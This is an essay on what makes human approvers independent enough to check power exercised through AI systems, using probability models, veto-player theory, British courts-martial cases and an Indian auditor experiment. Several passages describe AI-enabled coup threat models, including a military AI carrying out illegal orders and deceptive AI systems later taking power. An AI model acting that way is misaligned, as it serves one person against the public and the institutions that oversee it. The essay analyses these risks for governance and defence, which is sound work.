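# What makes humans in the loop independent enough to disperse power

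## What human approval is meant to do, and why the number of people is not enough

A human in the loop is a person who must act or approve before an AI system's output takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of facial recognition, where lawmakers in the European Union and Colorado want a person to verify the machine's identifications. For weightier tasks, such as directing soldiers or police, some proposals ask for several approving officials instead of one, on the reasoning that a leader who needs other people's agreement cannot do as he likes. How far that holds depends on who those people are and what the leader can do to them if they refuse.

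Suppose a country uses an AI system to plan and carry out mass arrests, and its law requires ten officials to approve each operation. In one version, the president chose all ten, sets their pay and can dismiss any of them at will. In another, the president chose two, the legislature three, the courts two and the regional governments three, and all ten keep their posts until a fixed date. The rule is the same in both versions. But if the president wants to arrest the opposition in the first, he only needs signatures from people who owe him their jobs, and if one refuses, a replacement can sign the same day. In the second, he has to persuade people whose careers he does not control.

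Each of the ten is a gatekeeper, a person whose approval or cooperation an action needs. A principal is the person or body whose instructions an official or AI system has to follow. The ten in the first country have a common principal, one who can select, reward or dismiss everyone whose job is to check the action. They lack independence, which here means that a gatekeeper can refuse the principal without the principal deciding the outcome or punishing the refusal.

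### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers needed people's cooperation long before anyone wrote approval rules for AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how much states have depended on their citizens to run the economy and the administration, fund both through taxes, and serve in the army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people limit the ruler in two ways. They can overthrow the government, or stand aside while someone else does, if it treats them too badly or harms the population they come from. They can also refuse a particular order, individually or as a whole organisation.

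The limit seems to weaken when a state needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. Such a state needs little taxation, its citizens take less part in politics, and it has money to keep the elites and the army loyal. AI might weaken the limit further, since an oil state still needs human soldiers.

The same dependence exists inside government offices, where it is less visible. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes a US federal workforce of nearly three million people whom no president could supervise. Career officials could delay, misread or quietly resist a directive, and often they did not know what the president wanted. American lawyers have argued for two centuries over the unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution places all federal executive power under the president's control.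 Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks the practical limits on that control always mattered more than the legal ones.

Large projects have also needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that anyone attempting something on that scale must convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. Much of the effect of needing their approval is probably invisible, because a leader who expects a refusal does not give the order.

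None of this makes the need for cooperation a reliable guard against abuse, since people have staffed genocides. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that dependence on people set outer limits, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Soldiers who can refuse a government's orders can also overthrow it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), count over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They attribute the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers are loyal too. Such institutional loyalty is to the law and purpose of an office rather than to the person at its head. Needing many people's cooperation therefore protects a country only to the extent that some of them are loyal to something other than the person giving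 the orders.

### What changes when AI does the work

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases its main argument on this dependence. Even a dictator needs military personnel, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that surpass the best human experts could replace all three. A leader must earn and keep the loyalty of human workers, whereas a developer could train AI systems to obey one person. A leader with such a workforce could stage a coup without human supporters, and could afterwards replace anyone who had helped.

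Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give reasons why people might build systems that obey one person even without a plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can reasonably argue that the machines should follow orders. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when the law is unclear or two authorities disagree about it. War or an emergency also shortens testing. In one of their scenarios, a military system is told to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, so it carries out some illegal orders.

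The argument assumes very capable systems that armies and ministries use widely, but parts of it hold even if the systems are less capable or less widely used. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the labour that mass surveillance requires. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people with Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program, now do what once took 2,000. That leaves fewer people who could refuse. Rozenshtein also reports that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used a language model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked, among other things, for a pledge of loyalty. This kind of sorting gives a leader an easy way to identify employees who might refuse.

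Even if rulers could not trust an AI workforce, the officials it replaced would not regain their leverage. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states govern by threat and that nobody can threaten or punish software, so it predicts that autonomous AI will leave these states less secure. That may well be right about a ruler's long-term prospects. Forethought similarly allows that a coup relying on deceptive AI systems might succeed until those systems took power for themselves.

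A more hopeful possibility is that AI models refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse such help even when Anthropic requests it. If this training works, it restores some of the lost friction. But it depends on the developer continuing to choose it, because whoever controls the training can train the next model differently.

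A human-officeholder requirement allows only accountable human officials to exercise certain state powers. It is meant to keep a point in the process where someone can refuse. Mei and Broyde (2025) observe in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that algorithms already allocate welfare and determine legal status, and they call these "acts of rule", though others see them as administration. Rulers once depended on people by necessity, and the requirement recreates that dependence by law, but the legal version is weaker in two respects. First, a ruler's decree could not move an army that refused to march, while a signature rule binds only if the ruler obeys it or the machinery enforces it. Second, rulers used to depend on hundreds of thousands of people, too many to handpick, while a president can handpick ten officials.

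### Errors, responsibility and power

People ask for human approval for at least three different reasons, and a person who serves one of them may be useless for another.

The most familiar purpose of human approval is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. When they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong, still a terrible rate but less than half as high. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

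A separate purpose of human approval is to assign responsibility. Somebody has to answer for the decision, in court or before the public, and a named official can do that without improving the outcome. Crootof and colleagues borrow the terms "liability sponge", for someone who takes the blame without having had real authority, and "moral crumple zone", for someone whose blame protects the system and its makers. Their example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this switched off safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

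The third purpose, dispersing power, means that the leader cannot act without the agreement of someone who is free to refuse. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop, and this is not among them, though they call the list illustrative. The closest is friction, as when a regulator slows high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. Delay alone gives little protection against a leader, because an obedient official will still pass the order on.

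A general who owes his career to the president can serve the first two purposes very well. He reads every plan the AI system produces, finds the mistakes, signs his name and accepts that a court may hold him responsible. If the plan is to occupy parliament, his diligence makes the occupation go more smoothly. A judge with a secure post and no military training would catch fewer mistakes in that plan but be a far greater obstacle to it.

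### Four conditions for one overseer, and what they omit

The most careful account of what a single overseer needs comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, who write as computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

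- Causal power: the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or a job too dull to hold attention can defeat this.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants what the role requires.

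The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

The scheme fits the EU's AI Act fairly well. Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers be able to understand a high-risk system, interpret its output, override it and stop it, which covers power, knowledge and self-control. The Act has little that corresponds directly to intentions. In both the Act and the scheme, the danger comes from the machine or from a flaw in the person watching it.

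The four conditions leave gaps when the danger is the overseer's own superior. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, but they count an unattractive option as a real one. An official who can press the button therefore has causal power in their sense, even if pressing it will end her career. Whether her intentions are fitting depends on how her role is defined, and if a president defines it as carrying out his wishes, his loyalists will fit it. Accountability is ambiguous in the same way, because it matters a good deal whether an official must explain an override to a court or to the person who wanted the output. Sterz and colleagues note that people may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining an override. Finally, the conditions describe one person at a time, so ten officials could each meet all four on an ordinary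 day and still share a superior who can dismiss them all.

### One refusal, step by step

One of the ten officials in the opening example is a prosecutor. When the president uses the AI system to arrest opposition politicians as terrorists, five things have to happen for her refusal to matter.

The person approving an order has to learn of it in time to act. The system may show her a list of names with risk scores, without showing that the people on it belong to the opposition. If the last hundred lists were sound, she may have stopped opening the files. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and Sterz and colleagues point out that it grows when a system is usually right. Events may also move too fast for her to intervene. Rozenshtein imagines an AI-run cyber counterattack that ends a minute before any officer hears of it. At this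 step, independence means having access to the facts and the system's reasoning through channels that the president's staff do not control.

Next she has to judge the order. A high score raises her own estimate, which is why some researchers would have overseers form their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. She also needs time, legal advice from someone who does not work for the president, and a standard to judge by. If her standard is what the president wants, she will approve the arrests. This step therefore depends on access again, and on institutional loyalty.

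She also has to be willing to refuse. That depends on her loyalties, which depend in turn on who appointed her and why. If a president chose her because she would agree, that choice decided her answer before she saw the list.

An official must be able to refuse without being punished for it. For-cause protection helps because it means she can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. Security of tenure also helps, by assuring her that she will hold office for a fixed term or until retirement. Her pay and personal safety need protection too. An official who expects to lose her post for refusing may never refuse at all.

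Last, her refusal has to stop the arrests. They go ahead anyway if the president can appoint a successor who signs, if the system runs without her approval, or if AI agents can take over her office's work. To make her refusal binding, she needs power that courage and job security don't give her.

The order can go through if any one of the five steps fails, although a dismissal or an ignored veto at least gives courts, legislators and journalists something to ask about. Adding officials helps when they are likely to fail at different steps or for different reasons. If all ten owe their posts to the president, dismissing one warns the other nine, and the tenth signature adds less the more closely their decisions are linked.

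## How much each extra person adds when their decisions are linked

Suppose an abusive order needs approval from all n gatekeepers, so that a single refusal stops it, and suppose the gatekeepers share one principal. With probability s the principal has secured them, perhaps by picking loyalists or by making dismissal a credible threat, and then every one of them complies. With probability 1 − s the principal has no such hold, and each gatekeeper refuses with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a stop is then

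(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The term (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that n people all comply when they are free to refuse. It shrinks quickly as n grows, so a large group that is free to refuse will almost certainly include someone who does. But the group is free to refuse only with probability 1 − s, so the chance of a stop never exceeds 1 − s, however many people have to sign.

### Ten people under one, two or ten principals

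Let s be 0.6 and q be 0.3, which are illustrative values and not data on real officials. Each person then refuses with probability 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. The chance that at least one person refuses is 0.20 with two gatekeepers, 0.33 with five and 0.39 with ten. The tenth person adds less than half a percentage point, and even a thousand people would not raise the chance above 0.40.

Now split the ten into two groups of five under separate principals, and assume that securing one principal's people makes it no easier to secure the other's. Each group stops the order with probability 0.33. The order gets past both with probability 0.67 × 0.67, about 0.45, so the chance of a stop rises to 0.55. With ten separate principals, all ten people comply with probability 0.88¹⁰, about 0.28, and the chance of a stop is 0.72. For m groups of g people each, the general formula is

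1 − (s + (1 − s)(1 − q)ᵍ)ᵐ

Each person has a 0.12 chance of refusing in every arrangement. The arrangements differ in how many separate means of control a leader needs. With four people under four principals, the chance that at least one refuses is slightly more than 0.40, which is higher than with any number of people under one principal.

The mixed panel in the opening example had four principals, who chose two, three, two and three of its members. With the same values of s and q, that panel stops the order with probability 0.66, so four principals achieve most of what ten would. If the president gives the order and can count on his own two appointees, the other eight still stop it with probability 0.57.

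The result depends heavily on why people comply. In both of the following cases, each person's chance of refusing stays at 0.12. If the principal secures the group only a fifth of the time and free people refuse with probability 0.15, ten people under one principal stop the order with probability 0.64. If the principal secures the group four times in five and free people refuse with probability 0.6, they stop it with probability 0.20. Someone who knew only how often each person refuses could not tell these cases apart.

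The model also assumes that principals are secured independently of one another, which is often false. The president, the legislature's majority leader and most regional governors may belong to one party, or may all fear the same general. If ten nominally separate principals have an even chance of acting as a single bloc, the chance of a stop falls from 0.72 to about 0.55, roughly what two groups of five would give.

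A single principal also faces a 0.72 chance of a stop if they have to win people over one at a time, with a 0.6 chance of succeeding with each person regardless of how the others decide. So a common principal is most dangerous when one act secures everyone's compliance, such as a purge that frightens the whole panel or a rule that lets the principal replace all ten people at once.

### When one willing official is enough

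All of this assumes that the order needs every approval. In many offices, any one of several officials can sign, so a leader who is refused can ask the next. A single official in the example stops the order with probability 0.12. If two officials under the same principal can each approve it alone, both must refuse to stop it, and the probability drops to 0.036. With three, it is about 0.01. Each extra official weakens the check by giving the leader another chance to find someone willing to sign. President Nixon got past two resignations at the Justice Department this way in 1973.

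Two interchangeable officials are a weaker check on the leader when they answer to different principals, because the leader can approach whichever is easier to secure. The probability that both refuse is 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.014, less than half the probability for two officials who share a principal.

A similar effect appears even when everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several altruistic agents who can each launch an initiative that affects the others. If each acts on personal judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because only one of them has to overrate it. A leader who needs one signature can use this effect deliberately by asking several people until one agrees.

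Knowing how many officials a rule names is therefore of little use without knowing how many of them must agree. "Ten officers are authorised to approve a strike" and "ten officers must approve a strike" describe nearly opposite safeguards. A rule's wording can hide this difference. For example, it might require three signatures but let the president's office choose which three of thirty eligible officials to ask.

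### Majority voting and correlated juries

A majority rule falls between these two. If six of ten must approve, it takes five refusals to stop an order. The table gives the chance that an order is stopped under each rule, using the same s and q as before.

| Arrangement | All ten must approve | Six of ten must approve | Any one may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One principal | 0.39 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
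| Two groups of five | 0.55 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Ten separate principals | 0.72 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Under the majority rule, the abusive order is less likely to be stopped when officials have separate principals than when they share one. Each official approves the order 88 percent of the time, so ten who decide separately will rarely produce five refusals at once. With a common principal, the refusals all fall in the 40 percent of cases where the principal has no hold on the officials, and in those cases five refusals are at least possible. The result reverses when refusal is more likely. If a principal secured people only a fifth of the time and free officials refused four times in five, a majority rule would stop the order with probability 0.79 under one principal and 0.89 under ten. Separation therefore helps under a majority rule only where the typical member would refuse. Where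 refusals are rare, they will stop the order only if the rule lets a small minority block it.

The standard argument for majority rule also assumes independence. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. The reverse holds if each is more likely to be wrong. Condorcet was concerned with honest mistakes, such as a jury might make, whereas officials may knowingly sign an abusive order, but the mathematics of linked votes is much the same in both cases.

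Keeping voters apart does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other still share evidence, language and methods, and that even a hot room can impair the judgment of everyone in it. These common causes can mislead many voters at once. A secret ballot stops ten officials from copying one another, but if they all read the same briefing, its errors can still mislead them all.

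*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarizes Krishna Ladha's 1992 work, which derived conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority is still more likely to be right than the average voter. The advantage shrinks as correlation rises, and strong positive correlation can keep the majority from approaching certainty however many voters are added. Ladha also found that negative dependence between groups, where one group tends to be right when the other is wrong, can improve the majority even if some voters are poorly informed. This is a reason to draw gatekeepers from institutions that have opposed interests as well as being separate.

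A closer match to the common principal is the opinion leader, an outsider who does not vote but whom each voter follows with probability π. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², so voters who follow the leader half the time have a correlation of 0.25. Karge also restates an earlier theorem's guarantee for large groups in terms of π. If voters are on average 30 percentage points more likely to back the right option than any wrong one, the guarantee holds only while π is below about 0.23, which means a correlation of about 0.05. Above that level, a majority may still do well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

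Correlation can also be turned into a head count. If n people have an average pairwise correlation r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent people, and no group, however large, gets past 1/r. In the example, the refusals of ten people under one principal have a correlation of 0.20, which makes them worth about 3.5 people. The formula strictly concerns the average of many votes and not the chance of a single refusal, but it lands close to the four separately controlled people who matched them above.

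In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases, compared with about 0.02 percent expected under independence. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people answering the same kinds of question were worth roughly four to six independent votes, so human panels also count for much less than their size, and might count for even less if all their members consulted the same AI adviser.

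*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) lets the correlation between members' votes differ between good and bad proposals. If votes are more tightly linked on bad proposals, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote. Capture would produce that pattern, since a principal has much more reason to line up ten officials behind an unlawful order than behind a routine one.

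### When a new veto adds nothing

Gatekeepers can be redundant without sharing a principal if they want the same things. The political scientist George Tsebelis studies veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a policy. His absorption rule, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), counts two chambers of parliament with the same political composition as one veto player. The upper chambers in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands duplicated the lower ones, so under this rule they added no veto players.

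*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) made the rule more general. If three parties sit on a line from left to right and each can veto a change, any change that both outer parties prefer to the present policy will also suit the middle party. The middle party's veto therefore adds no further constraint, and the outer two are said to absorb it.

The proof carries over to any number of issues if each player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. When all players but one prefer a proposal to the present policy, their ideal policies all lie on the proposal's side of the boundary halfway between the two options. If the remaining player's ideal policy is located among theirs, it lies on that side too, so that player also prefers the proposal and will never be the only one to object.

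Applied to an approval panel, this means that a new member matters only if she would refuse something that everyone already on the panel would accept. If officials differ only in how much abuse they tolerate, the strictest one decides, and nine more tolerant colleagues change nothing. France supplied an example when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament and refused to sign its government's ordinances. A president from that majority would have signed, and the same constitutional power would have made no difference. (The majority then passed the measures as ordinary laws, which did not need Mitterrand's agreement.)

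The rule is less suited to capture, because it takes each player's preferences as fixed. It counts two judges with identical views as one veto player, yet a leader who bribes or frightens one of them still has to deal with the other. The second judge therefore adds protection against threats, though not against persuasion. The rule can also overcount, because an official with strict views adds nothing if her principal can make her sign.

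It is harder to tell whose preferences match than the rule implies. In 1995 Tsebelis counted President Clinton and the two chambers of Congress, all controlled by Democrats after the 1992 election, as a single player and reported that deadlock was over in several areas. By 2000 Tsebelis described the three as close but not identical, and used the distance between them to explain why Clinton's health plan had failed. Their shared party had made them look more united than they were, so one should be careful about assuming that officials add no independent check just because a president's party appointed them.

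### What many vetoes cost

Each additional person with a veto can also block good decisions. If ten people each wrongly and independently block 2 percent of good decisions, together they block 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Twenty people would block a third. A rule that requires only six approvals out of ten would wrongly block almost nothing, but as the table showed, it would also stop very few abusive orders.

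A small group of people who answer to separate principals can protect about as well as a larger group under one principal, while wrongly blocking fewer good decisions. Four people under four principals wrongly block about 8 percent of good decisions and stop the abusive order with probability 0.40. Ten people under one principal wrongly block 18 percent, if their mistakes are independent, and stop the order with probability 0.39. A government that adds loyal signatories to its approval process may therefore gain little protection, even though it accepts most of the delay of a real check.

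Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied the same arithmetic to US federal programmes by multiplying the probabilities of the many approvals a programme needs. The product was so small that it was hard to see how any programme succeeded, a paradox Alexander describes in *Improbable Implementation*. Seventy independent approvals, each with a 95 percent chance, would all come through less than 3 percent of the time. Programmes do go ahead, and Bowen (1982) explained part of the reason by dropping the assumption that approvals are independent single attempts. Officials ask again after a refusal, combine several approvals into one package, and create bandwagons in which early agreement brings in the rest.

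These tactics help with the 18 percent, since a leader can resubmit a good decision the following week with a better explanation if one person blocked it by mistake. They also help an abusive leader. If attempts were independent, ten people under separate principals who stop one attempt with probability 0.72 would stop three in a row with probability only 0.38. People who refuse on conscience would probably be more consistent than that, but a rule that allows unlimited resubmission still protects less than one would expect from the number of signatures it requires.

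How much deadlock is worth accepting depends on the decision. Li and Hai show that the best threshold rises or stays the same as wrongful approvals become more harmful or bad proposals more common. Mass arrests and the use of troops at home are rare and hard to reverse, so a government could reasonably require everyone's agreement and accept some wrongful refusals. The same rule for welfare payments would leave many people without money they are owed.

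Giving many people a veto can also lead to the vetoes being removed or bypassed. Every government in the European Union's Council of Ministers had a veto in practice until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years. He also warns that where a political system cannot produce change, judges or bureaucrats may legislate in its place, or the regime may fall. A leader can more easily abolish a panel of gatekeepers if it has spent years blocking things the public wanted.

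### Can anyone measure the correlation?

For AI judges, measured correlations help predict how well a committee will do. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on questions with known answers. They estimated the correlations between models on half of the questions and tested their predictions on the other half. Including the correlations raised the share of variation in committee losses that they could predict from 84 to 97 percent. This method would be hard to apply to officials, because they do not vote thousands of times on cases with known answers.

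The US Supreme Court provides about as good a record of linked human decisions as exists. In *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court*, Lee, Broedersz and Bialek (2013) examined 895 votes from a period when the same nine justices sat together. The votes of every pair were positively correlated, even those of the most liberal and most conservative justices. If the justices had voted independently, about 1 percent of decisions would have been unanimous, but the average across 18 line-ups of the Court was 36 percent. The mathematician Lawrence Sirovich, whose work Edelman discusses in *The Dimension of the Supreme Court*, calculated that the nine acted like 4.68 ideal justices.

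The other four are not necessarily under somebody's control. *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006) points out that nine fully independent judges would be deciding at random, ignoring the facts and the law. Lee (2017), in *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century*, inferred how 36 justices who served between 1946 and 2016 would have voted together, and found that consensus still dominated, although many of them never served at the same time. Justices may agree because a case is clear, because they trained in the same tradition or because someone has power over them, and a count of matching votes does not distinguish between these causes.

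The pairwise correlation between people's decisions does not determine how likely the group is to stop an order. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy, and the chance that someone refuses can differ in the same way. The ten people under one principal in the example above have a correlation of 0.20 and stop the order with probability 0.39. Ten others might each refuse just as often, but share a single view on about one order in five, all approving or all refusing, and decide separately on the rest. Their correlation would also be 0.20, but they would stop the order with probability 0.60.

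The greater difficulty is that the record mostly covers routine business, where a leader rarely needs to pressure anyone. Ten officials whom the leader controls may disagree freely for years and then all comply with the one order that matters. The record also omits orders that leaders never gave because they feared a refusal. A low correlation on ordinary votes is therefore weak evidence of independence.

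An outsider can check in advance who appointed each gatekeeper, who can dismiss her and who sets her pay. The number of different names in the answers is a rough upper limit on the number of separate principals. The true number may be lower, since legally independent people can still act together because they belong to the same party or share a fear.

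## Who appoints the people who check

Appointers influence gatekeepers through selection and through the expectation of favours. A president who wants mass arrests can look for officials who already think such arrests are justified, or who have never refused anybody, and they will need no instructions afterwards. An official who hopes for promotion or a second term also has a reason to please whoever can grant it, even if she disagreed with the president when she took the job.

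A secure post helps much more against the hope of favours than against the selection of obedient officials, because it also protects an official whom the president chose for her obedience. The hope of favours can also affect officials the president never chose, since a new president inherits thousands who would like him to promote them.

Suppose 100 officials are eligible for a panel of ten, and 20 of them would refuse an unlawful order. If a lottery picks the panel, the chance that it includes at least one of the 20 is about 90 percent. If the president picks the panel and knows who the 20 are, the chance is zero. If he can identify only 15 of them and picks at random from the other 85 officials, the chance is 47 percent. Anything that tells a leader more about his officials, such as the software that sorted US federal employees' replies to a question about loyalty, makes the power to appoint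 more dangerous.

The effect of choosing who holds an office can last for decades, even without favours. US appeals judges hold office for life, yet *The Disavowal of Decisionism* (2024) links 11 percent of their retirements and 23 percent of their resignations between 1802 and 2019 to political cycles. Judges were more likely to resign after a presidential election if the president came from the party that had appointed them, and less likely to retire before one if the president came from the opposing party. Someone leaving the bench has little to gain from a president, so these judges probably still shared the outlook of the party that chose them.

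### Lance-Sergeant Findlay's court-martial

A British army trial shows what happens when one person appoints everyone involved. Alexander Findlay of the Scots Guards saw friends killed and mutilated while fighting in the Falklands in 1982. In July 1990, while serving in Northern Ireland, he drank heavily, pointed a pistol at soldiers from his own unit and threatened to kill himself and some of them. He fired two shots, which hit a television, then gave up the gun. A doctor later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. His case reached the European Court of Human Rights as *Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997).

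Major General Corbett, who commanded the army's London District, acted as "convening officer". He decided the charges, chose the type of court, and appointed both the prosecuting officer and an officer to assist the defence. He also assembled the five members who would judge the case. He named two himself, including the president, who was a colonel on the district's staff. Commanding officers picked the other three. All five members ranked below Corbett and served in units stationed in his district, and none had legal training. Corbett could also dissolve the court during the trial if he thought justice required it.

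Findlay pleaded guilty to seven charges, which left only the sentence to decide. His solicitor asked the court to let him serve his last few months and leave with his pension intact. The five officers sentenced him to two years in prison, reduced him to the lowest rank and dismissed him from the army, without giving reasons. The sentence had no effect until a "confirming officer" approved it. That officer was Corbett, who had also brought the charges, so Findlay had to ask him for a lighter sentence. Corbett upheld the sentence, as did two further reviewers, neither of them a lawyer. An English court then refused Findlay permission to bring a challenge, because the trial had followed the Army Act and there was no evidence of improper conduct.

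Nobody had shown that Corbett put pressure on anyone, and the Strasbourg court did not ask for such proof. To decide whether a tribunal is independent, it considers:

- how the members came to be appointed;
- their term of office;
- what guarantees protect them against outside pressure;
- whether the body appears independent.

An accused person's doubts about whether a tribunal appears independent must be "objectively justified". Findlay's doubts met this test because Corbett was central to the prosecution and every member of the court martial was subordinate to him in rank and within his chain of command. Corbett's power to change the sentence was a separate defect, since a tribunal must be able to give a binding decision that no non-judicial authority can alter. The European Court of Human Rights held that neither the members' oath to judge impartially nor the advice of a barrister, who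 had no vote and advised on sentence in private, corrected these flaws. Later reviews could not correct them either, because someone facing serious criminal charges has a right to an independent court from the start.

The British government did not contest the violation. Findlay got no compensation for his lost earnings, however, because the judges could not speculate about what a properly constituted court would have decided. This difficulty is common with appointments. Even when the rules plainly make a panel dependent on one man, hardly anyone can prove that this changed a particular decision.

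Corbett also assembled his panel for a single case he already knew. This gives an appointer more control than filling permanent posts does, because he can match the people to the decision. A president who chose ten officials separately for each operation an AI system planned would have the same advantage.

### Two courts-martial after the reform

A British statute of 1996 abolished the convening and confirming officers in courts-martial. Under the new law, a senior officer decided only whether to refer a case. Service lawyers prosecuted it, and separate court administrators chose the members of the court, who could not be under the referring officer's command. On 16 December 2003 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on two trials held under this law and reached opposite results.

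In *Cooper v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an airman sentenced by court-martial to 56 days' imprisonment for theft. At the time, the air force drew a court-martial's ordinary members at random from a list of volunteers. A civilian lawyer, the judge advocate, ran the trial and gave binding legal rulings in open court. The president was a wing commander in his last post before retirement, with "no effective hope of promotion" and no real fear of removal.

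The position of the two junior members was harder to defend because they still had careers to think about. An earlier judgment, *Morris*, had found that such officers lacked enough protection. In *Cooper* the government produced facts it had failed to mention before, above all that superiors could not report on how a member judged. Members also kept their votes secret, the most junior spoke and voted first, and detailed briefing notes explained how to deal with outside influence. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found these protections sufficient, although one judge who had sat in *Morris* agreed "not without hesitation". A non-judicial authority could still change verdicts and sentences. The judges disliked this but accepted it because a civilian appeal court made the final decision.

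In the European Court of Human Rights' *Grieves v. the United Kingdom* (2003), a naval court-martial had sentenced a sailor to three years for wounding. The navy also selected members at random, and it used a civilian administrator, which the judges counted in its favour. But its judge advocate was a serving naval officer whose ordinary job was to advise the fleet command. Under the practice of the time, comments on his performance in court could reach the officer who wrote his appraisals. This had not happened in Grieves's case, but the possibility counted against the navy. The navy also had no permanent president close to retirement, and its briefing notes were vaguer. The government argued that a naval officer would understand life at sea, but the judges replied that the navy had held all its courts-martial on land since 1986.

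Random selection had dealt with how both services chose members, but it could not change what those members might expect from their service afterwards. The air force had done more than the navy to address this. A country that drew its ten approving officials by lot from one ministry would face the navy's problem if the minister still decided their next postings.

These tests can seem to put form over substance. In 2002 naval courts-martial acquitted in 59 percent of contested cases, against about 37 percent in the ordinary Crown Courts, so they hardly seemed biased toward the prosecution. But the cases may have been weak, and like other records of routine decisions, the acquittal rate is little evidence of how a court would decide when an admiral badly wants a conviction. The tests can also err the other way, by approving a court whose members privately defer to senior officers.

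### The same auditors under two systems

An experiment can measure how much the way checkers are appointed changes what they do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The rules limited an auditor to three consecutive years at one plant, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently were not taking all the readings.

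Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which covered the cost of real measurements.
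- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants complied, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. The plants then cut their emissions, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

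Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. Because the firms were the same, better auditors cannot explain the difference. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did so more honestly when their income did not depend on the plant's approval.

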